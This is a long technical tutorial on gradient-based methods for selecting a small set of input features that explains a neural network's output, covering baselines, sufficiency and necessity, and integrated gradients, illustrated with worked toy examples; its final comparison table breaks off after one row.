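# Selecting a small set of input features that explains a neural network's output with gradients

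## What it means to explain an output by a small set of inputs

A trained neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into numbers, and people who rely on those numbers often want to know what in the input produced them. Attribution methods take one input at a time and score or rank its parts by how much each matters to a chosen output. Some of these methods look for a small subset of the parts, under a size limit, that accounts for the output by itself. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so these methods use gradients to find a good one.

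The output being explained is a single number. An image classifier computes a probability for every class, so an explanation has to pick one, such as the probability of "goldfish" for a particular photograph. A *unit* is whatever a method keeps or removes as a whole, such as a pixel, an image region, a token (a word or piece of a word), or an edge in a graph. Units can also be components inside the network. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers who study the inside of networks ask the same question about these components when they look for a small subnetwork that reproduces a behaviour.

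Most networks accept only complete inputs, so a method that removes a pixel has to put something in its place. The replacement value is called the *baseline*, and it can be black, grey, a blur, or the average over a dataset. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. A *mask* is a vector that records which units stay. It has one number per unit, where 1 keeps the unit's original value, 0 replaces it with the baseline value, and anything in between blends the two.

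The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input (or in the mask), that give the rate at which the output rises as that number increases and the others stay fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it to the coefficients of a linear model, which practitioners inspect to see what drives a prediction. The comparison holds only locally, because the slopes of a deep network change from point to point. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all units, whereas removing units one at a time requires a separate run of the network for each.

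### Dividing credit and choosing a set

Consider a toy sentiment model from Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*. It returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good"; failing that, 0.7 if it contains "nice"; failing that, 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" it returns 0.7. One could explain this by "nice" alone, since the model returns 0.7 with every other word gone. One could also give "good" a share, since without "nice" the score would still be 0.6. Both explanations are correct about the model, but they answer different questions:

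- How should credit for this output be divided among all inputs?
- Which k inputs are enough to reproduce it?

The best-known way of dividing credit is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. A unit's Shapley value is its *marginal gain*, the amount the output rises when the unit is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the units one by one. In the review, "nice" adds 0.7 if it comes before "good" and 0.1 if it comes after, so it gets 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 0.3. The shares sum to the full 0.7. Most methods of dividing credit likewise aim for scores that sum to the output minus the output at the baseline, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

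Ranking inputs by credit can fail to identify which ones are enough to reproduce the output. In the second review that Camburu and colleagues use, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the model's score is 0.9, and the Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The model returns only 0.7 when it is given the top two words, "good" and "nice", but 0.9 when it is given "very" and "good", even though "very" has less than a third of the credit that "nice" has. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that the axioms that uniquely define the Shapley value do not guarantee that it selects good subsets.

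Small sets, too, can lose information about which inputs the model used. Camburu and colleagues also describe a model that sums the sentiment on each aspect of a beer, and a review that finds the appearance amazing, the smell good and the taste bad. Smell and taste cancel exactly, so "amazing" and "appearance" are enough to reproduce the score, and the set omits two aspects that the model used. Which loss matters more depends on what the explanation is for. In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) explicitly choose to pinpoint only a few of several redundant features (features that carry the same information), and they leave aside applications where every copy should receive an equal score.

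### The number of possible sets

To state the second question exactly, number the units from 1 to n. For any set S of units, let G(S) be the value of the chosen output when the units in S keep their original values and all the rest take the baseline. G is a *set function*, meaning that it assigns a number to each set. The task is then:

maximise G(S) over all sets S with at most k units.

With 20 units there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 sets, and a computer doing a thousand network runs per second could try them all in under eighteen minutes. Exact Shapley values need the same number of evaluations, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for them at about 20 features.

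A standard 224 × 224 input image has 50,176 pixels. If we round this to 50,000, the number of possible sets of pixels has 15,052 digits. Even with a limit on size, there are about 1.25 billion pairs, which would take two weeks to check at about a thousand per second, and about 2.7 × 10^40 sets of ten. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-hard for general non-convex functions, and no known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

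Testing each unit alone would take only n runs, but the separate effects do not sum to the effect of the whole set. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways image regions interact. Some overlap, so the second adds little once the first is present. Some are complementary and raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. Others are distractors, which lower the output.

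### An example with three units

A small function is enough to show the effect of overlap. Let the output depend on a mask w = (w1, w2, w3) as

g(w) = 6(w1 + w2 − w1·w2) + 2·w3,

with a baseline of 0 for every unit. One can picture a photograph of a dog in which units 1 and 2 are the two eyes, either of which gives the animal away, while unit 3 is a collar that helps a little. The expression in brackets equals 1 as soon as either of the first two units is present, and the second one adds nothing. Units 1 and 2 are therefore redundant.

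| Units in S | G(S): output with only S kept | Output with only S removed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 8 |
| {1} | 6 | 8 |
| {2} | 6 | 8 |
| {3} | 2 | 6 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 2 |
| {1,3} | 8 | 6 |
| {2,3} | 8 | 6 |
| {1,2,3} | 8 | 0 |

For k = 2, the best sets are {1,3} and {2,3}, each worth 8, which is the whole output. Ranking the units by their separate values (6, 6 and 2) selects {1,2} instead, which is worth only 6. Shapley values lead to the same pair. Unit 1 adds 6 in the half of the orders where it comes before unit 2 and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 3. Unit 2 also gets 3, and unit 3 gets 2. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along the path from baseline to input, gives the same three numbers here. These numbers divide the credit reasonably, but using them to pick two units loses a quarter of the output.

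### Extending the set function to fractions

G has no gradient, because it has values only for whole sets, and nothing lies between keeping a unit and removing it. The remedy is a *continuous extension*: a function g that accepts fractional masks and agrees with G whenever the mask consists of zeros and ones. Axiotis and colleagues build it by blending the input with the baseline. If f is the network, x the input and x′ the baseline, then

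g(s) = f(x′ + s ⊙ (x − x′)),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A mask entry of 0.5 puts a pixel halfway between its baseline colour and its true one. Each value of g costs one run of the network.

Guillermo Owen's multilinear extension, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses to estimate Shapley values, agrees with blending when every mask entry is 0 or 1 but can differ when entries are fractional. It treats each mask entry as the probability of keeping that unit, independently of the others, and averages G over the resulting random sets. The three-unit function has this form, since w1 + w2 − w1·w2 is the probability that at least one of the first two units is kept. For a real network, the average runs over all 2^n sets, so one can only estimate it by sampling. Blending takes far less computation, but it gives the network partly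 faded inputs that may be unlike anything in its training data.

In the example, the slopes of g are 6(1 − w2) for unit 1, 6(1 − w1) for unit 2 and 2 for unit 3. At the all-zero mask they are 6, 6 and 2, which are the values of the units taken singly. With unit 1 already present (w1 = 1), the slope for unit 2 drops to 0 while that for unit 3 stays at 2, which shows that unit 2 is redundant with unit 1. So how useful a gradient is for choosing a set depends heavily on the mask at which one computes it. Integrated gradients uses masks along a straight line from baseline to input, greedy methods recompute the gradient after each round of selection, and mask-learning methods adjust the mask itself by following the slopes.

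### Sufficient and necessary sets

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* defines two properties of a set of inputs S, using a tolerance ε. S is *sufficient* if setting every other input to its baseline value keeps the output within ε of the original. S is *necessary* if setting the inputs in S to their baseline values brings the output within ε of what the network gives when all inputs are at baseline.

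With a tolerance of 2, unit 1 of the example is sufficient because keeping it alone gives an output of 6, which is within 2 of the full output of 8. It is not necessary, because removing it leaves the output at 8 as long as unit 2 remains. The smallest necessary set is {1,2}, whose removal lowers the output to 2. When units are redundant, keeping one copy is enough to keep the output high, but lowering it requires removing every copy. The best pair to keep is therefore {1,3} or {2,3}, while the pair whose removal lowers the output most is {1,2}.

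Some methods optimise for both properties at once. For image classifiers, *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores a set S by adding the class probability with only S kept to one minus the probability with S removed. The analogous sum in the example is G(S) + (8 − the output without S), which is 12 for {1,2} and 10 for {1,3}, reversing the earlier ranking. A weighted version, like the one in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, puts weight α on closeness to the original output and 1 − α on closeness to the baseline output. {1,3} then wins only if α exceeds two thirds. The network behaves identically in all these cases, so comparing two "best" sets requires first checking that both maximise the same quantity.

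*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) distinguishes the smallest sets, which have the fewest possible members, from sets that merely contain no unnecessary members. In the second film review, if any score of at least 0.7 counts as preserving the decision, {"very", "good"} is sufficient and stops being sufficient if either word is dropped. But it is not the smallest sufficient set, because {"nice"} is also sufficient. Methods that delete units until no more can be deleted guarantee only that the remaining set has no unnecessary members.

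### Insertion and deletion curves

An attribution method usually ranks all units, so the top k units form a candidate set for every k. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two curves for judging such rankings. The *insertion curve* plots the class probability as pixels are added, most important first, to an image without its content. A large area under this curve is good. The *deletion curve* plots the probability as pixels are removed from the full image in the same order, so a steep fall and a small area are good. *RISE* inserts pixels into a blurred copy of the image, to avoid sharp edges that a classifier might mistake for an object, and replaces deleted pixels with a constant value.

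In the three-unit example, the ranking 1, 2, 3 has the insertion curve 0, 6, 6, 8, and the ranking 1, 3, 2 has the better curve 0, 6, 8, 8. On deletion, the ranking 1, 2, 3 is better, with the curve 8, 8, 2, 0 compared with 8, 8, 6, 0 for the ranking 1, 3, 2. A ranking does well on insertion when its top units are sufficient and on deletion when they are necessary, and redundant units make the two measures disagree.

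Axiotis and colleagues score a ranking at level k by dividing G for its top k units by the highest G for any set of k units. At k = 2, the ranking 1, 2, 3 scores 6/8 = 0.75, and the ranking 1, 3, 2 scores 1. A perfect score at every level may be impossible, because a ranking's top k units stay in the set as k grows, and the best pair may not include the best single unit.

### Where the subset view came from

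Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues (2017), in *Streaming Weak Submodularity*, treated explaining a black-box classifier as maximising a set function under a size limit. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, constrained the output instead of the size. Their "sufficient input subset" is a smallest set of features that keeps the output above a threshold when average values replace all the others. They judged an exhaustive search infeasible and approximated it without gradients, by repeatedly removing the feature whose removal lowered the output least. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, introduced a measure for evaluating attribution methods, the softmax information curve (softmax converts a classifier's raw scores into probabilities). They started from a blurred image, sharpened the pixels that a method ranked highest, and plotted the class probability,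 as a proportion of its original value, against the compressed file size of the partly sharpened image. Axiotis and colleagues then turned this measure into the objective. They counted features instead of file size, defined attribution as the search for the k features that maximise G, and used the extension g to apply gradient methods to that search.

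## Setting up the problem: the output, the units and what replaces a removed input

Before maximising G(S), we have to choose which number to take from the network, what to treat as a unit, and what to put in place of a removed unit. Each choice changes G, so two people explaining the same prediction can correctly find different best sets. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). They add that the most commonly reported disagreements are between methods that compute different quantities and so should not be expected to agree.

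### Which output to explain

For a classifier, the output to explain is usually the probability of the top class. Axiotis and colleagues fix this class as the one the network predicts on the full input. This choice works for finding which features support the decision, but a set of features can score well on it and still misrepresent the network's confidence on the full input.

In this example, a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, receives a photograph of a cat with part of a dog at the edge. The classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which I will call the class's weight, and divides it by the sum of the weights to get the class's probability. Every weight is 1 at the baseline. Keeping unit 1, the cat's face, multiplies the cat weight by 6. Keeping unit 2, the cat's tail, multiplies it by 2, and keeping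 unit 3, the dog's ear, multiplies the dog weight by 5. On the full photograph, the cat, dog and fox weights are 12, 5 and 1, so the probability of "cat" is 12/18.

| Units kept | Cat | Dog | Fox | KL divergence from full output | Cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 0.667 | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0 | 2.48 |
| {1,2} | 0.857 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.196 | 2.48 |
| {1,3} | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.057 | 1.79 |
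| {2,3} | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.384 | 0.69 |

With k = 2, maximising the top-class probability selects {1,2}. The network then gives "cat" a probability of 86%, compared with 67% for the whole photograph, because the set leaves out the dog. Raising the limit to three would not help, since adding unit 3 lowers the score. Axiotis and colleagues point out that when a network is uncertain, selection can pick features that give "a much more confident output".

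Their alternative is to match the whole output distribution. If p_c is the probability of class c on the full input and q_c(S) its probability with only S kept, the objective is the log-likelihood

G(S) = Σ_c p_c · log q_c(S).

Maximising this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_c p_c · log(p_c / q_c(S)), which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The best pair is now {1,3}, which keeps "dog" as a plausible class. But this pair understates the probability of "cat", so it is a poor choice for someone who only wants the evidence for that class. The choice of objective matters most when the network's prediction is uncertain. If the network gives the top class a probability close to 1, the sum being maximised is almost entirely log q for that class, so both objectives favour nearly the same sets.

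A third option is the logit of the top class. In the table, {1,2} has exactly the same cat logit as the full photograph, because the dog's ear doesn't affect it, even though the ear lowers the probability of "cat". The logit therefore leaves out evidence for competing classes. Its advantage is that it avoids the softmax step, which makes gradients nearly vanish when the classifier is very confident. The slope of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses logits in integrated gradients to avoid the same problem with a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of softmax.

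The output need not involve a class. Many networks turn an image into an *embedding*, a vector that later computations use in place of the image. *HiLRP* (2026), an attribution method for image networks, explains the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a photograph and its mirror image. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so the explanation locates the pixels that make the representation insensitive to flipping, and it requires no labels. Explaining an embedding one coordinate at a time is less practical. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) says that embeddings usually have a hundred to a thousand coordinates, too many to inspect separately, so it combines their attributions.

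Language models produce sequences, so one must also choose which quantity to explain. Sarpong and Commey list the logit of a single token, the probability of a whole sequence and the correctness of the answer as possible targets. The same prompt can have a different set of important words for each target.

### Pixels or regions, tokens or sentences

Axiotis and colleagues use the finest possible units, treating each of the three colour values at each pixel separately. This gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 units. Cutting the same image into 16 × 16 pixel squares gives 196 units and only 19,110 pairs, which a computer doing a thousand network runs per second could check in about twenty seconds.

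Coarser units reduce the computation done after the gradient is computed, in methods that test candidates one by one or add a few units per round. They don't reduce the computation for the gradient itself, since one backward pass computes all the slopes in either case. When all the pixels in a region share one mask entry, the slope for that entry is the sum of the slopes that the pixels' own entries would have at the same mask.

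Every union of regions is also a set of pixels, so for the same area the best set of pixels always scores at least as high as the best set of regions. But the extra score may come from scattered dots that form nothing recognisable. Sarpong and Commey warn that fine-grained noise often dominates pixel-level attributions, and that readable maps usually need smoothing or grouping into regions. Axiotis and colleagues are less worried by grainy results because the aim is to explain the network, whose predictions need not follow human understanding of the image. I think the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone checking whether a classifier relied on the animal or the background needs regions, while pixels are better for measuring how little of the input the network needs.

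Grouping can also change which inputs look important. In the earlier review that calls a film both "nice" and "very good", ranking single words by Shapley value missed the best pair. If "very good" is a single unit, its Shapley value is 0.55 and that of "nice" is 0.35, so the ranking now puts the best single unit first. But the explanation can no longer show the effect of "good" without "very".

For longer texts, sentences are often more manageable than tokens. A passage of ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets, few enough to try all of them, and a complete sentence keeps words such as "not" next to what they modify. But a sentence may be selected because of just one word. Sarpong and Commey add documents, system prompts (standing instructions to a language model) and retrieved context to the possible units. They caution that attributions over different units are not directly comparable unless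 the study states how it grouped them.

### What to put in place of a removed unit

Many implementations use zero as the default baseline. The image this represents depends on how the network's software rescales its inputs. An all-zero input is a grey image for MobileNetV2, the image classifier that Axiotis and colleagues use, and a black image for some other networks.

A black baseline hides the importance of black pixels. Blending multiplies the difference x − x′ between a pixel and its baseline by the mask entry. If both are black, the difference is zero, so changing the mask entry doesn't change G, and the slope of G with respect to that entry is zero at every mask. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this on a photograph of a killer whale, where integrated gradients leaves the black parts of the animal unmarked. A grey or white baseline causes the same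 problem for grey or white pixels.

The article also gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction of high risk, although such a reading would be fatal.

Other baselines for images avoid this at some cost:

- **Blur** removes detail while keeping the broad layout of the picture. It favours fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred.
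- **Random noise** has no preferred colour, but some noise pixels will match the image by chance and hide what is there. Averaging over several noise images reduces this.
- **The most distant image** pushes every colour value as far as possible from the original. No pixel can hide, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the picture that it is supposed to lack.

One can also replace the units outside S with values from inputs drawn from the data and define G(S) as the mean output. Each evaluation then takes one network run per draw. Expected gradients applies this averaging to integrated gradients. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, found that it often overrates irrelevant background. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object that it weights poor and good baselines equally.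 They compute an attribution from each baseline, count how many of its top features they must mask to reduce the output to a chosen fraction of its original value, and give more weight to baselines that need fewer. They report gains of 10–35% over expected gradients on their main measures. The masking step also needs a replacement value, so the method still depends on one baseline that someone has to choose.

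Text requires a different kind of replacement because words are discrete, so a mask can't remove part of one. But language networks convert each token into an embedding, which a mask can act on. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) multiplies a token's embedding by its mask value, so a value of 0.25 shrinks the vector to a quarter of its length without changing its direction, and 0 gives the zero vector. Some networks have a better option, a special mask token. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) learned during training to predict tokens hidden behind one, so the mask token's embedding already represents missing information.

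### When the altered input is unlike the training data

A photograph with most of its squares blacked out is unlike anything in an ordinary classifier's training data. The network still computes an output for it, but training did little to determine that output. G(S) then mixes the effect of losing the removed information with the effect of giving the network an unfamiliar input.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows that masking irrelevant parts of an input can change a network's prediction. In its example, a network correctly detects a tumour on a full brain scan, but predicts "healthy" when irrelevant parts are blacked out and the tumour is left visible. The errors consistently favour "healthy", so an explanation may credit irrelevant patches with supporting the tumour diagnosis when they only keep the scan looking like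 a normal input. The paper measures this bias as the KL divergence between how often the network predicts each class on clean and on masked inputs. For example, if a network calls 50% of clean scans healthy but 90% of masked ones, the divergence is 0.37.

Dishonest developers can also exploit this problem. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that some explanation methods generate.

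One remedy is to replace the removed inputs with realistic values from a generative model. This keeps inputs closer to the training data, but it requires a second model that must be validated, and it changes which inputs count as sufficient. Suppose that two inputs are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 with equal frequency, and that the network returns the first. Suppose also that, in an example where both are 1, we keep only the second. If the first takes its value from a random example, the average output is 0.5. If a perfect generative model fills in the first, its value is 1 and so is the output. The second input then counts as sufficient, although the network never uses it. In-filling is appropriate for finding what information is enough to predict the output, but it can mislead about which inputs the network uses.

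Retraining the network on masked inputs is another remedy, but the explanation then describes a different network. Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the network unchanged and learn a linear correction of its logits, so that predictions on masked inputs agree with those on the originals. The paper recommends fitting a separate correction for each proportion of masked units, because the bias varies with that proportion, and each fit takes little compute. On brain scans, the correction improved the explanations of two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, judged by whether the top-ranked features were enough to maintain the original confidence. I would use it with some caution for subset selection. Its training target remains "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour, so it can partly restore a prediction whose evidence has been removed.

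### Baselines that give a neutral prediction

Requiring a realistic input still leaves many to choose from. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the choice should depend on the question being asked. People who compute Shapley values often compare with the whole training sample, a random part of it or a few cluster centres, because these are representative or convenient. But the standard question is why a model gives this output rather than its unconditional prediction, which it makes without information about the particular case. Hentschel concludes that the natural reference for this question is a localised portion of the observed data.

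The same argument applies to selecting a set, which has to account for the difference between the full output and G(∅), the output when every unit is at baseline. Suppose a scan gets a probability of 0.95 for "healthy" and a black image gets 0.90. With a tolerance of 0.1, the empty set is already sufficient, so the explanation is blank. For a scan with a tumour, the selected patches would have to overcome the 0.90 probability of "healthy" that the black image already gets. A baseline with a neutral output avoids both problems.

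A "neutral" output can still mean different things. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) starts from the principle that a baseline should be uninformative. One could take this to mean equal probabilities for all classes, or 0.5 each for "healthy" and "tumour". But if nine in ten scans in the data are healthy, an unconditional prediction of "healthy" would be near 0.9. For a healthy scan scored at 0.95, the difference to explain is 0.45 with the first baseline and about 0.05 with the second. Both baselines are reasonable, but they suit different questions. A neutral output is also not enough by itself, since an image of pure noise might produce one. Using observed data, as Hentschel does, guards against that.

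In medicine, a natural baseline is often a contrasting case. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) compares heart recordings with a recording at rest. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines the ideal version as an input with a neutral prediction that differs from the original only in the features responsible for the prediction. All other features have x − x′ = 0 and get no credit, just as black pixels get none against a black baseline, but here that is the intended result. However, constructing such a baseline requires finding the responsible features first, so most of the selection happens before the attribution method runs.

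Yang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, references that the network processes much like the input. Their example is a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and to 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 10 to x₁ and 6 to x₂ at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The order reverses even though the slopes at both points are 3 and 1. To avoid this, their method groups training examples by the network's outputs and draws references from the input's own group. This is reasonable for describing how the network behaves around an input, but it suits subset selection poorly because such references already produce an output close to the original, leaving little for a selected set to account for.

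### Sufficient, necessary or both

The last choice is whether to look for a sufficient set, which shows how little evidence the network needs, or a necessary set, which shows what to remove to undo a decision. Axiotis and colleagues mention a related option, in which G(S) is the most the output can change when only the units in S are altered.

Requiring a set to be both sufficient and necessary usually makes it larger, but *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proves a limit on how much. Suppose one set is sufficient and another is necessary, each keeps its property when more units are added, and the tolerance is less than half the gap between the full output and the baseline output. Then some set has both properties and is no larger than the two combined. If one of the original sets contains the other, the larger one has both properties. In the earlier dog example,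 the pair of eyes has both. Region-search methods often optimise a score that combines sufficiency and necessity. All these definitions hold only for the chosen baseline, and guaranteeing a result for every possible replacement value requires a formal proof.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. For a selected set, a reader needs at least the following to know which problem it solves:

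- the exact output, such as the probability or logit of a named class;
- the units, their number and any grouping;
- the baseline, including settings such as the width of a blur, and the output that it gives on its own;
- the number of samples and the random seed, if the baseline comes from data or a generative model;
- the size limit k, and whether the set should be sufficient, necessary or both, with the tolerance and any weighting between the two.

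## Ranking all inputs once with integrated gradients

The simplest way to choose k units with gradients is to score every unit once and keep the k highest. Integrated gradients (IG) is the best-known scoring method. It meets several formal standards for dividing credit, but it doesn't choose the best pair in the three-unit example. Its top two units are the two redundant eyes, which are together worth 6, while the best pairs are worth 8.

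### The formula and its numerical sum

For a network f, an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of input i as

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt.

The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to input i as the whole input moves in a straight line from the baseline (t = 0) to its original values (t = 1). Multiplying this slope by x_i − x′_i gives an amount of output. The masks along this path are (t, t, …, t), and a unit's score is the average slope of g with respect to that unit's mask value along the path.

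In the example, g(w) = 6(w1 + w2 − w1·w2) + 2·w3. At the mask (t, t, t) the slopes are 6(1 − t) for units 1 and 2, and 2 for unit 3. Averaging over t gives scores of 3, 3 and 2, which add up to the full output of 8.

For a real network, a computer replaces the integral with the average gradient at m evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. With 20 points (t = 0.05, 0.10, …, 1), the example's scores are 2.85, 2.85 and 2, which sum to 7.7 instead of 8. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum and increasing m if the gap is too large. Each point takes one gradient computation, regardless of the number of units.

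### What the axioms require

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG with axioms because they could not establish by experiment whether its scores were good. If removing the top-scoring pixels lowers the output, the scores may be good, or the network may be reacting to an unnatural image. Three of the axioms are central.

*Sensitivity* requires that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this for a function that equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is 0, so the gradient gives x a score of 0. IG averages a slope of 1 over half the path and 0 over the other half, then multiplies by 2, which gives a score of 1, equal to the change in output.

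*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks whose outputs are equal for every input get the same scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards through the layers, violate it. They use finite differences instead of gradients, and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so the scores can depend on how the network is implemented.

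*Completeness* requires the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′). It implies sensitivity, because when x and x′ differ in only one feature, that feature has to receive the entire difference in output.

Many other methods satisfy these three axioms. A *path method* integrates gradients along a path from baseline to input, which need not be straight. Eric Friedman proved that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two further axioms: an input that doesn't affect the output scores zero (*dummy*), and the scores for a weighted sum of networks are the same weighted sum of their scores (*linearity*). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs (*symmetry*). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives IG from other combinations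 of axioms. Sarpong and Commey caution that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so IG still rests on assumptions.

None of the axioms concerns the output when only k units remain, and in the example they lead to the wrong pair. By linearity, the scores for g are the scores for 6(w1 + w2 − w1·w2) plus the scores for 2·w3. Unit 3 has no effect on the first part, so units 1 and 2 split the 6, getting 3 each by symmetry. Only unit 3 affects the second part, so it gets the 2. Every method that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry must therefore return 3, 3 and 2.

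### Why redundant units crowd the top

Axiotis and colleagues analyse the problem by comparing a unit's IG score with its marginal gain when nothing else is present, G({i}) − G(∅). They prove that the two differ by at most

½ · max |Σ_{j≠i} H_ij(w)|,

where the maximum is over all masks w and all units i. H_ij is a second derivative of g: the rate at which the slope for unit i changes as the mask entry for unit j increases. To get the marginal gain, one would average the slope for unit i while only that unit enters. IG averages it while all the other units enter too. By the time they have reached t, they have changed the slope by at most t times the maximum, and t averages ½ over the path.

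In the example, H_12 is −6 and no other pair interacts, so the bound is 3. Units 1 and 2 each have a marginal gain of 6 and an IG score of 3, so the gap equals the bound. Unit 3 doesn't interact with any other unit, and its IG score equals its marginal gain of 2.

Interactions between features can reverse the sign of a score. For example, in a regression on two data points, suppose feature 1 has the values (1, 0), feature 2 has the values (1, 1), and the targets are (1, 2). The coefficients −1 and 2 fit the targets perfectly. If G is minus the squared error, it is −5 with no features, −1 with feature 2 alone and 0 with both. IG gives feature 1 a score of −1 and feature 2 a score of 6. Feature 1 looks harmful because its score is negative, but adding it to feature 2 removes the remaining error.

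Estimating the marginal gains more accurately would not fix the selection, because ranking by the exact gains also puts the two eyes on top. Choosing the second unit well requires knowing its gain once the first has been selected, and no score computed only for the empty set provides that.

Axiotis and colleagues call a group of units redundant if the output depends only on the largest of their mask entries. They prove that IG with a zero baseline gives every unit in such a group the same score, so copies of one strong feature can fill the top of the ranking and push out everything else. Fixing a selected copy in place and running IG again gives the other copies a score of zero.

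Completeness limits how far this crowding can go, but it can also push important redundant features down the ranking. If we extend the example's formula to a dog with m redundant eyes, any one of which is worth 6, IG gives each eye 6/m. With two eyes, each scores 3 and outranks the collar, which scores 2, but with four, each scores only 1.5 and falls below it. Someone using this ranking to pick the single best unit would then choose the collar, worth 2, over an eye, worth 6.

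### When equal credit is the right answer

Equal scores are appropriate when the purpose is to find every input the network can use. If a lender's model can infer an applicant's ethnicity from either a postcode or a surname, an auditor needs to see both, because deleting only one would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The pair {1,2} that IG selects in the example is also the best pair to remove. Equal scores are also appropriate for dividing an amount. IG corresponds to a rule from economics for sharing a project's cost among its participants, and Sundararajan and colleagues mention insurance premiums as a case where the numerical scores matter.

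Identical scores can reveal a fault in the network. When the same researchers applied IG to a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule got identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. A method that kept only one atom from each group with identical scores would have hidden the pattern.

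### Other scores and other paths

*Gradient times input* is similar to IG but needs only one backward pass, because it multiplies x − x′ by the gradient at the original input alone. In the example, it gives each eye 0 and the collar 2, since each eye makes the other's slope zero. The top two are then the collar and either eye, which happens to be a best pair. But the method ranks the collar first even though it is the worst single unit, and a fourth unit with no effect would tie with the eyes.

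SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting scores. This removes much of the speckle from attribution maps, but applying it to IG in the example leaves the scores at 3, 3 and 2 because independent noise averages out.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, attribute the speckle to the straight path, which can cross regions where irrelevant pixels have steep slopes. Their method adapts the path to the network by moving only the pixels with the smallest absolute slopes, such as the lowest 10%, towards their original values at each step. It keeps completeness and implementation invariance, but each step depends on the one before, which prevents evaluating the points for one image in parallel. In the example, the collar moves first. The eyes then move together, because whichever is behind has the smaller slope, and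 the scores are again 3, 3 and 2.

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does almost the reverse, looking for the path whose scores have the greatest variance, so that a few pixels receive most of the credit. Its method, SAMP, approximates this path by repeatedly taking the pixels whose slope times remaining distance is largest and moving them all the way to their original values. In the example, SAMP moves one eye first and gives it 6. The other eye's slope is then zero, so SAMP moves the collar next and gives it 2, and the other eye gets nothing.

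| Method | Scores of units 1, 2, 3 | Top two | Output with only these kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0, 0, 2 | {1,3} or {2,3} | 8 |
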